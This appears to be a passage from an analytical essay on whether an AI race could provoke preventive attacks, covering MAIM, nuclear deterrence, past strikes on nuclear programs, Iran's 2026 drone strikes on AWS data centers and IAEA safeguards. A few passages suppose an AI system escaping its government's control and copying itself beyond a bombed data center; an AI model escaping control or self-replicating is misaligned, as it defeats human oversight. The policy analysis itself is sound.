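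"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, goes against that advice. A Chinese official who took its comparison with the Conquistadors seriously would have more reason to attack American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja respond in AI Frontiers that states would have a motive to attack even without MAIM. This defense holds if the advantage is real or if governments will come to believe in it anyway. But if the advantage is doubtful, repeated warnings of total dominance help spread the fear they want to manage through deterrence.

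China may not share that fear. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, espionage would make far more sense for China than a preventive attack.

### Whether the danger comes before or after a breakthrough

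Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, considers the period before AGI the most dangerous. She builds on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Robert Jervis, who analyzed the dilemma in the 1970s, attributed much of it to uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst. Kreps expects this uncertainty to be severe while governments know that AGI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

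She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the uncertain period. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions, and so misread each other less often. She admits that such systems could also repeat and compound their users' mistakes.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the danger is speed. Companies and governments that rush cut corners on safety and security, and he expects the consequences to grow as armed forces adopt AI. In one of his scenarios, a "flash war" (by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010), automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. In another, a state launches a preventive attack on a rival whose AI could soon neutralize the attacker's nuclear deterrent. Brundage notes that Cold War governments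 had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and to set up talks between their armed forces. Governments may not have that long with AI, because companies overtake one another within weeks or months.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves room for a long, nervous wait. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the long wait that Kreps assumes will not happen.

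The commitment problem also weakens Kreps's argument. Openness can prevent wars that start because states misjudge each other, but not wars started by a declining state that judges its rival correctly. If China could see that an American laboratory was a few months from a decisive breakthrough, it would have more reason to attack than if it were unsure. A faster race would also leave the two countries less time to adjust their bargain in small steps. Her argument is stronger if AGI brings no decisive advantage, because openness would then show a nervous rival that it had little to fear. She assumes only moderate openness, such as published test results and visible computing clusters, and accepts that a country betting on a temporary edge might prefer secrecy.

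Mueller reminds both camps that a motive is not enough to start a war. Leaders must also decide that force is worth its risks, and in the past 80 years they have rarely thought so when the target was another state. He still thinks the state that is losing the race may attack before the breakthrough to stop its rival, and that the winner may attack afterwards to keep its monopoly. The winner would be much more likely to attack if AI had also freed it from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

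### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Fearon doubts that AI could free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. If retaliation remains possible, the commitment problem is less likely to lead to war. A state that loses the AI race is still safe from conquest, so it has less reason to attack beforehand. Attacking the leader would also carry a risk of nuclear war that far outweighs any plausible gain.

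His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a contest between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A contest between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. AI could make a country far richer and its army far better without changing how nuclear contests work.

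In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how a state might defeat a rival's second strike. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear forces at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses that stop any surviving missiles. They had addressed the same question in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article.

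Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for sounds that the water distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes. Winter-Levy thinks the results would still be probabilistic. Underwater drones have little endurance, a rival could sabotage sensors near its coast, and a submarine's owner could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine.

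Winter-Levy allows for temporary openings. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. But to use such an opening, the United States would also have had to find the rest of the Soviet arsenal at the same time.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which keep moving and can hide under netting or in tunnels. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to find every launcher, because the defender can keep adding decoys. Fearon relies more on the argument that a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and no country can rehearse one against a real enemy. He does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably calculate the chance of success.

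An attack on command systems might not require missiles. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay for Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether AI could hack the systems that transmit launch orders, or whether drones could assassinate the American president, who alone can authorize a launch. They note that the weapons themselves use simple, old technology and are not connected to any network a hacker could enter. Fearon proposes disconnecting command systems more thoroughly and having crews check messages against random codes on paper. He adds that such an attack would probably disable the arsenal only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

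Missile defense would have to stop nearly every warhead, and Fearon thinks rivals have many ways around it. They could build missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys or stop relying on missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

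Many of these countermeasures take time, and Lalwani grants that very rapid progress in AI could change the calculation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the prospect of a counterforce strike, an attack that cripples the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. But speed helps the attacker less than it first appears to, because even if AI invented a new submarine detector in a week, the attacker would still have to manufacture it and deploy it across an ocean, perhaps while its rival watched. Cyberattacks are the exception because software doesn't have to be manufactured, so command systems are probably the weakest point in the argument that a country could still retaliate.

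A state may also doubt a deterrent that would in fact survive an attack. Lalwani expects that a president would have some doubt about an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. But the Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, and Chinese leaders could not count on American doubt in any case. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened state might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling the order. Either would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but accepts that efforts to restore a deterrent could be dangerous and that fear of a first strike could reinforce itself in a crisis.

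Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes were too low for Washington to credibly threaten to use them. A country ahead in AI might win many such wars. If that country were China, the United States might be unable to stop its expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also expects early users of AI to gain in fights over marginal territory, but he does not consider this revolutionary. In the earlier example, nuclear weapons might keep the declining state's share from falling to 5 but not from falling to 30. A sane government would not start a nuclear war over the smaller loss, but it might well order a cyberattack that it expected to get away with. Mueller thinks small, deniable attacks are the hardest to deter.

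Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that become threats in their own right, and Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI might seize control of weapons and start a war. Fear of retaliation can restrain a rival government, but an AI system that has escaped that government's control has no cities to lose. The case for MAIM rests partly on the danger of such a system, so Fearon answers its argument about dominance but not the whole case.

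### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Strategists who doubt MAIM have looked for other ways to make a preventive attack less tempting. Mueller reviews the basic options, which are to protect one's own AI projects, threaten to punish an attack, or reassure the rival. Protection is expensive in advance, and the rival can attack whatever is left exposed. The threat of punishment is weak against a small attack if the attacker may never be identified. If the threat is only to damage the attacker's own AI projects, a state that is losing the race may welcome the trade. Reassurance depends on trust, which changes slowly. The options also conflict, since a state cannot both fortify its data centers and leave them exposed as proof of good faith.

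Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to create biological weapons. Washington would gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Most of all, it would prepare American society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI, through stronger cybersecurity, better protection of infrastructure and practice at operating when systems fail. It would also keep enough capacity to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

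The promise not to attack is itself subject to the commitment problem, because a state facing permanent defeat has little reason to honor a pledge it made when it felt safe. Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He relies on the other measures, and on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, to keep either side from becoming desperate. He accepts that a single decisive threshold could still make one side desperate, though he thinks his plan would reduce the effect somewhat.

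He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own, but he does not discuss the difficulty that would arise if China did the same. Each side would see less of the other, and a hidden data center built for protection would look much like one built for a secret bid for dominance.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that does not require a promise from China and relies less than Mazarr's on gradual progress. They call it AGI Rideout, a name that recalls nuclear forces that can ride out an attack and still retaliate. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as adversaries acquire them. It would try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open, rather than stake everything on winning the race or try to slow it. This would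 limit the harm to the United States if China got ahead, and so give Washington less reason to strike first.

Resilience does less to ease Chinese fears. If the United States is ahead, China has the stronger motive for a preventive attack. A resilient American industry would make such an attack less likely to succeed, but American dominance would still alarm China just as much, and Chinese leaders might see the new countermeasures as offensive capabilities. American companies may also refuse to pay for resilience, as Mueller admits in his 2025 chapter. Jackson gives them a commercial reason to pay, since a company able to contain AI accidents keeps more of the technology's benefits.

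The countermeasures are a harder problem because Frelinger and Mueller want them to keep pace with an adversary's weapons. If those weapons improved as quickly as Hendrycks and Khoja expect during a recursion, the United States would probably need AI nearly as capable as its rival's to keep up, so it would have to race after all.

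## The historical record of attacks on weapons programs

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all plan for an open attack by one government on another's AI project, which has not yet happened. But governments have attacked unfinished nuclear programs several times, and people who want to control AI draw on those attacks. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent for striking data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the long American effort to stop Iran from building a bomb.

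### Proposals to strike data centers

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asks governments to be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated". He does not suggest that a government should attack a rival to stay ahead in an AI race.

*Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces a series of Twitter posts in which he defended the idea. He argues that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty meant to work may require sanctions or even war. He distinguishes this lawful force from violence. He also wants the allies to announce well in advance what they would attack. In his example, if Britain, the United States and China believed that a large training run might kill everyone, they would destroy a Russian data center even if they were certain that Russia would answer with nuclear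 weapons. He thinks the worst outcome would be for Russia to go ahead because it expected them to back down.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article objected that Yudkowsky's proposal goes well beyond enforcing a treaty, since it would allow attacks on countries that never signed it. Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal is extraordinary. He does not expect governments to adopt it.

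The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would let members take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be proportionate and a last resort, and members may not use them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Members also agree not to retaliate if they are targeted.

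These terms cover two different acts. When a member breaks the treaty and the others destroy its hardware, they are enforcing rules it accepted, including the rule against retaliation. A country that never joined has not accepted those rules, so a strike on it is a preventive attack, even if a large coalition carries it out and gives fair warning. MAIM requires no treaty and leaves each state to judge when its rival has gone too far.

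The 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor precedent for the enforcement Yudkowsky has in mind. Israel acted alone against an NPT member whose reactor was open to IAEA inspectors, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War is a much closer precedent. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and inspectors spent the next several years finding and destroying what remained of the nuclear program while the United States and its allies kept up the threat of force. Yudkowsky could fix the weakness in his argument by citing this case instead, but it is also discouraging, because Iraq admitted the inspectors only after losing a war.

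### What past attacks achieved

The delays in the table are estimates of how much extra time the target needed to be able to build a bomb. Most are disputed.

| Target | Method | Estimated delay | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli airstrike | Disputed, since Iraq had no organized weapons program at the time | Iraq started a secret weapons program, which ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
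| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli airstrike | Apparently permanent | No retaliation and no known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet computer worm | From almost nothing to about two years | Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and expanded enrichment |
| Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites, Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American airstrikes and missiles | Roughly three to nine months | Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites |
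| Iran's leadership, armed forces, arms industry and some nuclear sites, 2026 | Israeli and American airstrikes and missiles | No measurable change by May 2026 | Iran attacked the Gulf states, and inspectors were still shut out in November |

The essay in Minval states that Israeli airstrikes destroyed the nuclear programs of both Iraq and Syria. This seems right for Syria, which had a single reactor, apparently of North Korean design. Losing it ended the program. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than a decade, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate.

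The claim is wrong about Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi documents and scientists' recollections that earlier scholars had lacked. She finds that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a bomb but had no dedicated weapons program when Israel bombed the reactor. The reactor was badly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret program to enrich uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than the plutonium route, but it did not depend on a large reactor that Israel could bomb again. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

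Yudkowsky argues that without the Israeli attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is possible, because Saddam might have started a weapons program even if Israel had not attacked, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests otherwise. The attack closed off one route to the bomb and gave Iraq a much stronger reason to look for another. A war that Iraq had started for unrelated reasons then stopped the second attempt.

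Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, the Cornell political scientist who thinks a faster AI race might be safer, studied the wider record in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They statistically compared the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government bombed another country's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with the far more numerous cases in which it did neither. Attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged widely, and when the country with the nuclear program was highly autocratic. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they assessed whether bombing had delayed the programs by estimating how far each would have got without it. Some attacks caused a delay, while others made little difference to when the target could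 have had a bomb.

The first study's findings closely fit the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and still disagree about a great deal. Delaney's estimate assumes that China attacks American AI projects, but the findings suggest that an American attack on a Chinese project may be more likely, because the target in the nuclear cases was usually an autocracy.

### The strikes on Iran

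Iran is the best recent test because the attackers were powerful and the target was large and well protected. Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the attack had obliterated the program. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported within days that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had initially estimated a setback of only a few months.

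American intelligence later became somewhat more optimistic. According to LB.ua (2026), relaying a Reuters report, analysts estimated before the attack that Iran could make a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in nine to twelve. The later estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second war. The new campaign had concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, and the enriched uranium was apparently still there. Former intelligence analyst Eric Brewer said it was probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach.

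These figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so the period begins only when Iran makes that decision. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in the autumn of 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair the bombed sites, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. By that measure, the strikes have already delayed the program for more than nine months. But while they did a great deal of damage to the program the attackers knew about, they also made it harder to find out about the rest. Inspectors could no longer say where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a further plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors see.

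### The easy cases

All of this evidence comes from attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Governments mostly choose targets that cannot hit back hard. Israel and the United States bombed Iran after Israel had badly weakened its air defenses and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few bombs, but did not do so. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but decided against it, in large part because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Fuhrmann and Kreps include attacks that governments only considered, which helps to explain when leaders use force. But nobody can observe what those attacks would have led to. The average result of past strikes is therefore too optimistic a guide to what would happen if China struck an American data center.

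The choice of targets also biases the record in the other direction, because governments are most tempted to bomb the programs of determined enemies, who are more likely to rebuild. An attack on a half-hearted AI project might end it, as happened with Syria's reactor program.

Having nuclear weapons does not make a state immune to attack either. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had been fighting off an invasion for more than three years and had little left to lose by escalating. Neither the United States nor China would be in that position if it decided to attack a training run.

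### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war also included an attack on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS confirmed that Iranian drones struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began the war, and that a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-center industry, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale.

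The damage seemed manageable at first. In the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said that Amazon plans for the loss of a single data center by having others nearby take over its work, but that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity. That is roughly what happened. A second group of facilities in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that AWS announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. At about the same time, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy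 of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and that Amazon had restored only five in each place.

Iran attacked an enemy's infrastructure during a war with other causes, and does not appear to have been trying to slow the development of AI. The Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to establish what part the facilities played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to the Croatian technology magazine Bug. They later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. As *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes, the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Mueller anticipates this kind of wartime attack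 in a footnote to his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, where his example is a war over Taiwan.

Iran's drone attacks do resolve one technical doubt about MAIM by showing that a state can put a large data center out of action for months without nuclear weapons or an advanced air force. Fires, power cuts and water from firefighting added to the damage. Mueller also points out that defenses can fail to deter an attacker who has little to lose by trying, even when the chance of success is poor.

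Iran's strikes on AWS data centers in Bahrain and the UAE are little evidence that a state would dare to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centers. Bahrain and the UAE have no nuclear weapons, and although AWS is an American company, the United States was already bombing Iran. No known AI training run stopped because of the strikes. The data centers housed ordinary cloud services, and the affected customers included banks, payment companies and food-delivery apps.

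The strikes may have affected AI indirectly, by making investors nervous. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt complex of AI data centers, but OpenAI, the expected first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September, according to the Hindustan Times. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing anti-drone defenses near the sites. Amazon and Microsoft, however, are going ahead with new data centers in Saudi Arabia. So far, the attacks have mostly changed where companies want to build and how much protection they want. Iraq and Iran made similar changes after attacks on their nuclear sites.

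### Data centers as targets

A data center that trains the most advanced models is in some ways an easier target than a uranium plant. These data centers tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but no one has yet put a data center with several gigawatts of AI chips underground.

The advantage lasts only while developers need a few huge sites. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, expects that outsiders could keep track of the world's ten largest data centers but would find the top hundred much harder, and the top thousand harder still. If developers learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites, an attacker will face the problem Israel faced after 1981, when Iraq replaced one conspicuous reactor with a scattered, secret program. Unlike Iraq, an AI developer would not need to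 switch to a harder technology, though it would lose some efficiency in moving data between sites.

The hardware is expensive but replaceable. By the estimate in the Hindustan Times article, each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, so the planned Emirati complex would cost at least $250 billion. For a superpower in a race it believes to be decisive, the supply of chips would probably matter more than the money. Brundage observes that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines it uses. American firms can order replacements from TSMC but may have to wait, while export controls prevent China from freely ordering the best chips. The same strike would therefore set back a Chinese project for longer than an American one. This is awkward for MAIM because China, the state most likely to want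 to sabotage the leader, would get the smaller delay from a strike.

A trained model is harder to destroy than the building that houses it. AWS lost only the data that customers had stored solely at the damaged sites, and a developer that keeps a copy of its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in another city would still have the model. Iran managed to save its enriched uranium even though uranium is heavy, dangerous to handle, and fixed in quantity. Weights are easier to save because they can be copied onto a few disks. An airstrike can deprive a rival of the computing power it needs to finish a training run or operate millions of copies of a model, but it cannot erase weights stored elsewhere. A strike meant to prevent superintelligence therefore has to come before training ends. If a system has already escaped and copied itself elsewhere, bombing the original data center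 will probably achieve nothing.

Specialists in nonproliferation call the time between a decision to build a bomb and its completion the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep it at about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI could plausibly take hours or even seconds, though others might take months, and he stresses that nobody knows yet. Israel spent years watching the construction of the Osirak reactor before attacking it. A government that expected a breakout time of a few weeks would have to strike much earlier or on far less evidence.

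In one respect, data centers are better targets than the nuclear record suggests. Iran would be almost as dangerous if it got the bomb six months later, but in an AI race a six-month delay might let the saboteur catch up.

An attack on a large American data center would differ in kind from any past strike on a nuclear program, and better knowledge of Osirak would not change that. Hardly anyone in Baghdad or Damascus relied on the reactors that Israel destroyed, whereas an attack on the data center might shut down hospitals and payment systems along with the training run. It would look much more like an attack on the country as a whole, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

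### Strategists on preventive attack in an AI race

Whether an AI race would tempt states into preventive war is the subject of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They work through three scenarios and conclude that such a war is unlikely. They consider it relatively more likely that a state would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

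In issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarizes a later version of their study, in which the two researchers consider four factors: how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The nuclear record is most useful for judging the second and third. It suggests that attacks usually delay a program but seldom end it for good, and that governments avoid them when the victim can do serious harm in return. These patterns support the conclusion that preventive war over AI is unlikely. To make it even less likely, the two recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, which is close to what Mazarr wants and the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors advise.

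The nuclear record gives less support to their view that a monopolist is the more likely attacker. During the American nuclear monopoly, Washington expected the Soviet Union to become a dangerous rival, and several prominent people called for a preventive war. Truman did not start one, perhaps because the American arsenal was too small or the Soviet army too close to Western Europe. A government with superintelligence might have fewer such worries, but the American monopoly is the one clear case of a single country holding a decisive weapon.

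### Whether the threat alone could be enough

Supporters of strikes can reply that this history is irrelevant because a credible threat may never have to be carried out. MAIM and Yudkowsky's call for explicit warnings both rest on that hope. A record of attacks also leaves out every case in which a threat was enough.

South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early nuclear weapons programs under American pressure, but neither feared American bombs. Minval's essay attributes their decisions to threats to withdraw military support, along with security guarantees and access to markets. Iran is a better example of a program that the threat of attack may have restrained. Both American intelligence and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped designing warheads in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, though fear of attack is not the only possible explanation. Yet Iran went on enriching uranium for two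 more decades, despite repeated Israeli and American warnings. The threat of attack may have kept Iran from building a weapon while doing little to stop it from getting close.

That would be a respectable result for nuclear weapons, because having enriched uranium is recognizably different from having a bomb. It would be much less reassuring for AI, because recursive AI development may have no recognizable last step, and a state that gets as close as it dares may already have most of what its rivals fear.

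Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Iran's history gives this hope some support, since Iran agreed to strict nuclear limits in 2015 after years of sanctions and talk of airstrikes. Since the bombing, similar pressure has had the opposite effect. In July 2026 American intelligence judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it.

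Threats persuade only if the target believes that complying will spare it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the attack of June 2025. Iran was also enriching uranium far beyond any civilian need at the time, so accepting inspectors had not removed its enemies' reasons to attack. Chinese officials deciding whether to open their data centers to Americans might still conclude that the visits would mainly help someone choose targets.

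## The record of the IAEA and the case for an AI agency

The job of the IAEA's inspectors is limited to checking whether nuclear material is still where its owner says it is. Admitting them does not protect a country from attack, and the agency has never claimed that it would. Altman and others who want a similar agency for AI hope that inspectors could check computer chips in the same way, and that governments would then act on the findings. The IAEA has been rather better at inspecting than governments have been at acting on what it finds.

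### How safeguards work

When a country without nuclear weapons joins the NPT, it must declare all its nuclear material and describe the plants that handle it. It also has to keep national accounts, which the agency audits much as a bank examiner would. For each part of a plant and each accounting period, inspectors calculate a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

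Even without theft, a plant's plutonium measurements can differ from its records, because plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every instrument has some error. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium from about 25 years of work at its Tokai reprocessing plant. Officials later explained most of the gap without finding any theft.

The problem grows with the size of the plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed Rokkasho to do, with a measurement error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms, for the year. If inspectors want to catch 95 percent of thefts and raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 times the error, or some 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year, seal containers and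 put cameras in storage halls. If a seal is broken, they have to measure the contents again, though the break does not prove theft.

The agency judges losses against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* gives the official figures as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics have long thought them too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that skilled designers could build a 20-kiloton bomb with 3 kilograms of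 plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

The agency also sets timeliness goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion. The usual goal is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The goals differ because a country could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within days or weeks, but might need most of a year to do the same with natural uranium.

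If a country cannot or will not explain a discrepancy, the inspectors' findings go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. As Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the agency inspects, evaluates and recommends, but it cannot punish anyone.

### Failures to detect and failures to enforce

The IAEA failed to detect a large weapons program in Iraq. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) treats this as the one exception to an "extraordinarily successful" record of safeguarding, but the failure came from the agency's method, which began with whatever a country chose to declare. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them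 on the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash effort to make a bomb from the declared fuel, which it hoped to extract between two visits. The Gulf War stopped the work.

The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. A country that accepts it must report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that involves no nuclear material. It must also admit inspectors to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and let them wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium in a building. But the protocol is voluntary, and in 46 countries that had a full safeguards agreement without it, the agency could conclude only that the material those countries had declared was in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report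 2024* (2024).

In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration, but governments failed to stop the weapons program. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency analyzed samples and found within months that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. It asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council did little more than urge the country to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the North Korean reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in 2006. The agency has reported that it could not apply safeguards in the country from the end of 2002 until July 2007 and has applied none since April 2009.

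Iran's case involves failures of both detection and enforcement. Inspectors did not know about its enrichment plant at Natanz until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. They then established that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Enforcement had worked, but it took 13 years. In 2018 the United States left the agreement, although the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day.

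Inspectors have since lost track of the 440 kilograms of uranium, which was enriched to as much as 60 percent and contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's timeliness goal for such material is one month, but by November 2026 the agency had not checked it for about 17 months. This year's NPT review conference ended without agreement, as had the previous two, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

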